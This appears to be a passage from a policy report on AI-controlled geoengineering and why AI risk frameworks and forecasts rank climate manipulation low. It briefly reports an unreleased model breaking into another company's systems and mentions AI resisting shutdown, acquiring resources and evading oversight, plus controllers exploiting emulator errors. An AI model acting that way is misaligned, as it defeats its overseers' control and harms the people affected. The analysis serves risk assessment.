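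In *Solar Geoengineering Strategies Based on Reinforcement Learning*, Quan, Koll and colleagues (2025) let a learning program control the distribution of particles for stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) in a simplified global climate model. It found stable and plausible strategies within several dozen simulations, and the best strategy depended on when the injections began. This shows that the method can succeed in a simplified model, but a real SAI project could not start again after a bad attempt.

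Emulators are particularly risky because a learning program searches for whatever earns the highest reward, so it may find actions that look good only because the emulator gets their effects wrong. This is most likely in conditions unlike those in the emulator's training data, such as those stratospheric aerosol injection would create. *No Epoch Like the Present* (2026) notes that a vast proportion of research on climate emulators does not test them outside the range of their training.

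Researchers have started to test climate emulators on stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) and similar scenarios. *Spatiotemporal Pyramid Flow Matching for Climate Emulation* (2025) describes an emulator that takes the amount of particles in the stratosphere as an extra input, and its developers held out one climate model's SAI simulations to test it. *Optimal scenario design for climate emulation* (2026) reports a test on an extreme case similar to SAI, but the test covered only global averages, so it could not show whether the emulator would miss a regional drought.

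Dubey, Abbot and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Optimizing Geoengineering Interventions Using Differentiable Climate Models*, give an example of how far an emulator can go wrong. They raised the sea temperature by 4°C in three models. The land warmed by 3.8°C and 3.9°C in the two models that included physical equations, but by only 1.8°C in the one that had learned entirely from past weather data. A controller trained on that last model could badly misjudge how much cooling the land needed. The researchers who trained programs on emissions policies suggest running the finished strategy through the original climate model as a safeguard.

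### When the objective is only an average

Dubey and colleagues show that a controller can also do harm when its model is accurate and it does exactly what its operators asked. In their main experiment, a program chose every eight days how much to cool each of five bands of ocean at different latitudes. Its job was to return the land to the temperatures it had before the oceans warmed by 4°C.

They tried two objectives. One counted only the average temperature of all land, while the other also counted how the errors were spread across it. The difference follows from a simple identity. If *d* is the gap between the actual and the desired temperature at each place, then

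average of *d*² = (average of *d*)² + variance of *d*.

Suppose half the land is 2°C too warm and half is 2°C too cold. The average error is zero, so a controller that uses only the average has nothing left to correct. The variance is 4, so an objective that includes it would account for these errors.

| Result in the model | Objective: average land temperature | Objective: average and pattern |
|---|---|---|
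| Average land warming removed | 93% | 92% |
| Share of the cooling applied near the equator | 34% | 21% |
| Reduction in the squared temperature error across the land | About 12-fold | About 27-fold |
| Equatorial rainfall | Too little, by about as much as it had been too high | Close to normal |

The two strategies were equally good by the usual headline measure. But the first concentrated its cooling on the equator, under the tropical rain belt. Cooler seas there weakened the rising air that produces the rain, and the region dried out. Neither objective included rainfall, so this drying did not count against the strategy. The first strategy also used about 10% less cooling, so it might look like the better choice to someone who saw only the amount of cooling used and the average temperature.

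The program chose its strategy in a simplified model where it cooled the sea directly. The model left out the particles and the ocean's response to them, so its exact numbers are little guide to a real deployment. The broader problem also appears in more realistic work, including an earlier SAI study that Dubey and colleagues cite. The controllers in that study tracked the global average temperature and two broad temperature differences, and they did not restore rainfall until the researchers made it an objective too.

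Someone still has to decide which regions' rainfall the controller's objective includes. If a government included only its own territory, a very capable controller might cause a drought on another continent because this would not affect its score. The simulated drought in the Sahel suggests how serious that could be. More intelligence alone would not fix the problem, because a better controller would pursue the same bad objective more effectively.

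People could change the objective after seeing the damage, but they might not recognise the damage quickly. In the study by Petchetti and Visioni, a statistical program needed 8–14 years of data to tell one careful spraying strategy from another. Governments would therefore need to check rainfall, harvests and other effects in several models before spraying began, and keep monitoring those effects afterwards.

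Operators might not have to give an AI continuous control. When Dubey and colleagues held the cooling in each band at its long-term average, the result was almost as good as when the program changed it every eight days. If the same were true of real stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI), operators could use an AI to design a plan, have other scientists check it, and then follow it themselves. They would still have to change the plan after a large volcanic eruption, but people could approve each change.

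## Where forecasts and risk frameworks place climate manipulation

Climate manipulation does not appear on the main lists of dangers that AI companies and regulators check new AI systems for. The omission looks like a judgement that the danger is small, though none of the lists includes a reason. RAND examined climate manipulation directly and could not say what an AI would contribute. Forecasters have usually grouped it with ordinary climate change, and nobody seems to have published a current probability for a deliberate attack on the climate, with or without an AI.

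### What regulators and companies look for

In July 2025 the European Commission released a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with EU law. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* reproduces the appendices, which specify four systemic risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents that a model makes easier or worse
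- loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model
- large-scale cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

Releasing a potent greenhouse gas would be a kind of chemical attack, but the wording refers to weapons, and most readers would take it to mean poisons.

Companies that sign the Code must also follow a structured process to find other risks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025). The Code suggests about a dozen areas to consider, including the environment. A company could therefore add climate manipulation to its own list, but the Code does not specifically require it.

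The companies' own frameworks are similar. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. OpenAI is studying five more, including long periods of unsupervised action and help with nuclear weapons. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework, partly because an unreleased model had broken into another company's systems. In September, OpenAI still used the framework's cyber threshold to classify its Astra model.

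Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for AI that could sabotage high-stakes work, and for AI that could automate research in fields such as energy, robotics and weapons. According to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025), members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agree on a similar core set of risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, advanced cyber threats, and advanced autonomous behaviour.

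Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) had set similar priorities in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. They divided the risks into malicious use, competition between AI developers, accidents inside organisations, and rogue AI. Their main examples of malicious use were bioterrorism, releasing uncontrolled AI agents, propaganda and surveillance, though they added that these were only the examples they could foresee.

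The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, a review by experts from many countries, judged current AI systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control, according to Axios. If that is right, AI-run industry could not yet heat the planet against people's will. The finding covers only today's systems and does not rank the ways a future AI might do harm.

The agreement between these lists is weaker evidence than it appears, because the lists draw on one another. OpenAI acknowledges that its criteria drew partly on Meta's framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document from May 2026, takes its definition of systemic risk from Californian and EU law. The Code takes international approaches into account. If an early list mistakenly left out a danger, later ones could easily repeat the omission.

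### Why a severe danger may not qualify

OpenAI tracks a danger closely only if it meets five criteria, and applying them to climate manipulation suggests why it might be missing.

The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A drought across the Sahel would easily meet that threshold. The harm must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Deliberate heating is slow, but it would probably qualify because nobody has a practical way to remove the greenhouse gas from the air. Overcooling probably would not qualify, because it fades within a few years of the last aerosol flight.

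The other three criteria are harder to meet. There must be a plausible causal path that advanced AI enables, and RAND left that part of its heating scenario unclear. Testers must also be able to measure the relevant abilities. They can measure persuasion and planning, but no existing test shows whether a model could build and run a chemical industry.

Finally, the harm must be "net new", meaning that the same actor could not have caused it at that scale or cost with the tools available in 2021. The United States or China could start a solar geoengineering programme without advanced AI, so harm from their doing so would hardly count as net new. The harm would count if AI allowed a small group to start such a programme.

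The EU Code similarly requires a systemic risk to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Speed, irreversibility and the ability of a few actors to cause disproportionate harm only strengthen the case for classifying a risk as systemic. Under both documents, whether a danger qualifies therefore depends largely on how much AI adds to it, and even an enormous danger could be excluded if AI makes little difference to it.

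Leaving the climate off the lists also matters less if companies control the abilities an attacker would need. The Code treats deception, long-term planning, evading oversight and controlling physical systems as possible sources of risk, whatever a model might use them for. One of OpenAI's research categories covers a model that can survive, resist shutdown and acquire resources. These abilities overlap heavily with RAND's four requirements. Anthropic names energy and robotics among the fields where automated research could threaten international security, although its tests focus on AI research for now.

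However, the Code might not cover a badly designed controller for stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI). The program that dried out the tropics in the experiment by Dubey and colleagues did not deceive anybody or resist shutdown. It was also specialised, whereas the Code applies to general-purpose models. The operators of a solar geoengineering programme would need their own safety rules.

### An environmental risk that is not manipulation

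Chin's paper is one of the few that include the environment in a list of catastrophic AI risks. It covers six risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; cyberattacks; sudden loss of control; gradual loss of control; environmental risk; and geopolitical risk. For each, Chin describes a path from hazard to event to consequences.

The environmental path starts with data centres, whose heavy energy use increases demand for electricity from carbon-intensive sources. The resulting emissions harm the environment. Chin classifies this risk as unintentional and notes that, unlike the other hazards, it does not depend on what an AI model can do.

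This is a side effect of building AI, so it is almost no evidence about whether an AI could manipulate the climate. In the paper's example of sudden loss of control, a superintelligent AI kills everyone with bioweapons and drones, rather than through the climate.

The side effect is also small so far. Chin cites an estimate that the 200 leading digital companies account for 0.8% of the world's energy-related emissions, or roughly 0.3 billion tons of carbon dioxide a year. The UN climate panel's best estimate is that a trillion tons of carbon dioxide warms the surface by about 0.45°C. If these companies emitted ten times as much for a century, the warming would be

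0.3 × 10 × 100 ÷ 1,000 × 0.45 ≈ 0.14°C.

That would make climate change slightly worse, but it is about a tenth of the warming people have already caused. To cause a catastrophe by itself, AI would need the far greater industrial expansion that Yudkowsky and Soares describe.

Chin chose the six risks partly because people commonly discuss them, and did not estimate how likely or severe each one is. The paper therefore gives no basis for ranking environmental risk against the others, or for ranking deliberate manipulation below environmental risk as a whole.

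### What forecasters have estimated

The closest thing to a probability comes from Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events and earn points for accuracy. In October 2018 a user called Tamay started a series of questions there about what might cause a global catastrophe. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* gives the resulting probabilities as of September 2023, weighted toward forecasters with better records.

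| Cause | Catastrophe by 2100 | Near-extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 6.16% | 3.39% |
| Nuclear war | 2.86% | 0.06% |
| Engineered pathogens and other biotechnology | 1.52% | 0.07% |
| Other risks | 1.52% | 0.13% |
| Natural pandemics | 0.62% | Not given |
| Nanotechnology | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| Climate change or geoengineering | 0.00% | 0.00% |

A catastrophe here means that the world's population falls by at least 10% within five years. For near-extinction, it must also fall by at least 95% within 25 years. The zeros are rounded from values below 0.005%, or one in 20,000.

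Another question in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) gives a very different impression from those results, which seem to put the climate firmly last. In it, people estimate how likely a global catastrophe, if one happens, is to be "due to either human-made climate change or geoengineering". By August 2025, 279 people had answered, with a median of 10% and the middle half of answers between 2% and 40%. About a year earlier, with 261 forecasters, the median was 5% and the mean 18.5%.

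The catastrophe column in the table adds up to about 12.7%. If a tenth of that came from the climate, the probability would be

12.7% × 10% ≈ 1.3%,

which is more than 250 times the highest value that would round to zero. The dates and weighting differ, and different people answer each question, so inconsistency is unsurprising. It does mean that nobody should put much weight on the zero.

Metaculus's definition of a catastrophe can also exclude slow disasters. If the population shrank by 1.5% every year, it would halve in about 46 years but never meet the definition, because it would lose only about 7% in any five years. Nuclear war and pandemics kill quickly enough to count, but a heating attack that lasted fifty years might not. The definition in *A Fate Worse Than Warming?* has no five-year limit.

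Even a reliable answer would not isolate deliberate manipulation, because the question combines it with ordinary climate change. A catastrophe in which an AI heated the planet on purpose could also plausibly belong in the row for AI.

Metaculus's points system gives people little reason to be careful about such distant questions. One user joked that the best strategy is to choose the lowest possible probability of extinction, since nobody will be around to lose points if it happens. Another estimated a roughly one in 10,000 chance that, in 2100, Metaculus will still exist and the user will be alive and still care about the score.

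In 2022, Good Judgment, a company that recruits people with strong forecasting records, asked its forecasters about climate change and human extinction. *Superforecasting long term risks and climate change* reports their combined estimate of a 1% chance that climate change will be a necessary cause of human extinction by 2100, though it might not be sufficient on its own. Most forecasters saw no path to extinction, but some thought billions of deaths were possible.

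The question's wording helps explain why 1% is so much higher than the Metaculus figure for near-extinction. Good Judgment Open's public version, *Will climate change be a cause of human extinction by 2100?* (2022), uses the same definition of a cause. The answer would be yes if a war killed everybody and would not have done so without climate change. This forecast is about how warming might contribute to other disasters, and includes no estimate for deliberate heating.

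The philosopher Toby Ord made similar estimates in *The Precipice* (2020). He put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the following century at about 1 in 1,000 from climate change and the same from nuclear war, compared with 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 10 from AI. An existential catastrophe means extinction or any other permanent loss of humanity's potential. Ord's table of risks has no separate figure for geoengineering.

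One forecast concerns solar geoengineering alone. Metaculus' *Will large scale solar radiation management be used* (2020) shows a 45% chance that somebody will use solar geoengineering on a large scale against climate change this century, based on only 47 forecasters. It covers use rather than harm, and gives no probability that such a programme would end in termination shock.

Estimates of the total danger from AI are no more helpful. Axios quotes several, from Elon Musk's 20% to AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99%, without breaking them down by route. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who has given a figure of 10–20%, told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess".

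### How the routes compare

There are no good probabilities for these routes, so it is more useful to compare what each would require. The entries below are rough judgements based on the evidence so far. "Heating" means deliberate heating with potent gases.

| | Engineered pathogen | Cyberattack | Nuclear war | Climate manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Weeks to months | Minutes to days | Hours, then years of hunger | Years to decades |
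| Material needed | Very little, because it reproduces | Computers and access to the target | Warheads, which already exist | Millions of tons a year for cooling, hundreds of millions in all for heating |
| Visibility | May go unnoticed until people fall ill | May go unnoticed until systems fail | Obvious almost at once | Visible well before the worst harm |
| Chance that some people survive | High, especially in isolated places | Very high | Very high | Very high for cooling, but none for heating of about 20°C |
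| What AI adds | Scarce expertise | Finding and exploiting flaws without human guidance | Mainly deception or access to weapons | Planning and persuasion, with no clear decisive step |

Pathogens differ most from climate manipulation in the material they need. A pathogen copies itself, whereas someone has to manufacture every ton of gas. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people already have the skills and access to create new pathogens, and they fear that AI assistants could greatly increase that number. A large stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) programme is limited by a lack of aircraft rather than a lack of knowledge.

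Pathogens also leave much less time to respond. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the omicron variant of COVID-19 infected a quarter of the United States and half of Europe within 100 days of its detection. A hundred days into a fifty-year heating attack, the attacker would have released about half a per cent of the gas.

AI's contribution to cyberattacks is already clear. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a model that can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. It was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's highest level of concern. No comparable result shows an AI supplying a missing step in a plan to change the climate. However, a cyberattack would probably have to trigger something else, such as a nuclear launch or the collapse of food supplies, to kill a tenth of humanity.

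To start a nuclear war, an AI would have to get past the people who control the weapons. That could be extremely difficult, but a single success might be enough, whereas an attempt to heat the planet would have to keep succeeding for years.

Climate manipulation looks like the least promising route to a global catastrophe when judged on speed, material, visibility and what AI adds. The ranking changes for extinction, because it matters much more whether anyone survives. Extreme heating could in principle leave no refuge, whereas a cyberattack would leave some and a nuclear war probably would too. People concerned only with extinction therefore have more reason to study climate manipulation than people concerned with a catastrophe that kills 800 million.

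### Too hard, or hardly studied?

Climate manipulation may be missing from the lists because specialists have considered it and judged it too hard. The engineering evidence would support that judgement, at least for individuals and small groups. The frameworks also tend to cover dangers that a company can test for, and no laboratory test would show whether a model could take over a chemical industry.

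The other explanation is that hardly anybody has studied the risk. Chin and the industry lists start from risks that people already discuss, and forecasters have not been asked about climate manipulation separately. The RAND study is valuable partly because it examined a case that others had ignored, and found a stronger physical threat than RAND had expected.

The omission of a risk from a list doesn't show which explanation is right, because it fits both equally well. A record of the dangers each company considered and rejected, with reasons, would be much better evidence. The EU Code requires companies to search for other risks, which could produce such records if the companies published them.

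Both explanations are probably true in part. Specialists have good reasons to doubt that a small group could cool the planet, but they have much less research on deliberate heating or a badly designed controller. This gap justifies a modest amount of further study before anyone treats the low ranking as settled.

A low priority is also compatible with a terrible worst case. Suppose, purely for illustration, that deliberate heating had a one in 100,000 chance of killing all eight billion people this century. The expected number of deaths would be

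8 billion ÷ 100,000 = 80,000.

According to Metaculus figures, engineered pathogens and other biotechnology have a 1.52% chance of killing at least 800 million people, which gives about 12 million expected deaths. Heating that killed everyone would need a probability of about one in 660 to match that. People who also count future generations lost to extinction would give heating more weight, but they would still need a rough estimate of its probability.

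Priority also depends on who can reduce the danger. An AI company can restrict a model or monitor its use, but it can't control how much potent greenhouse gas the world's factories make. The governments that agreed to the Kigali Amendment can limit that production. Deliberate heating could therefore deserve low priority in an AI company's tests and higher priority among the officials who regulate those gases.
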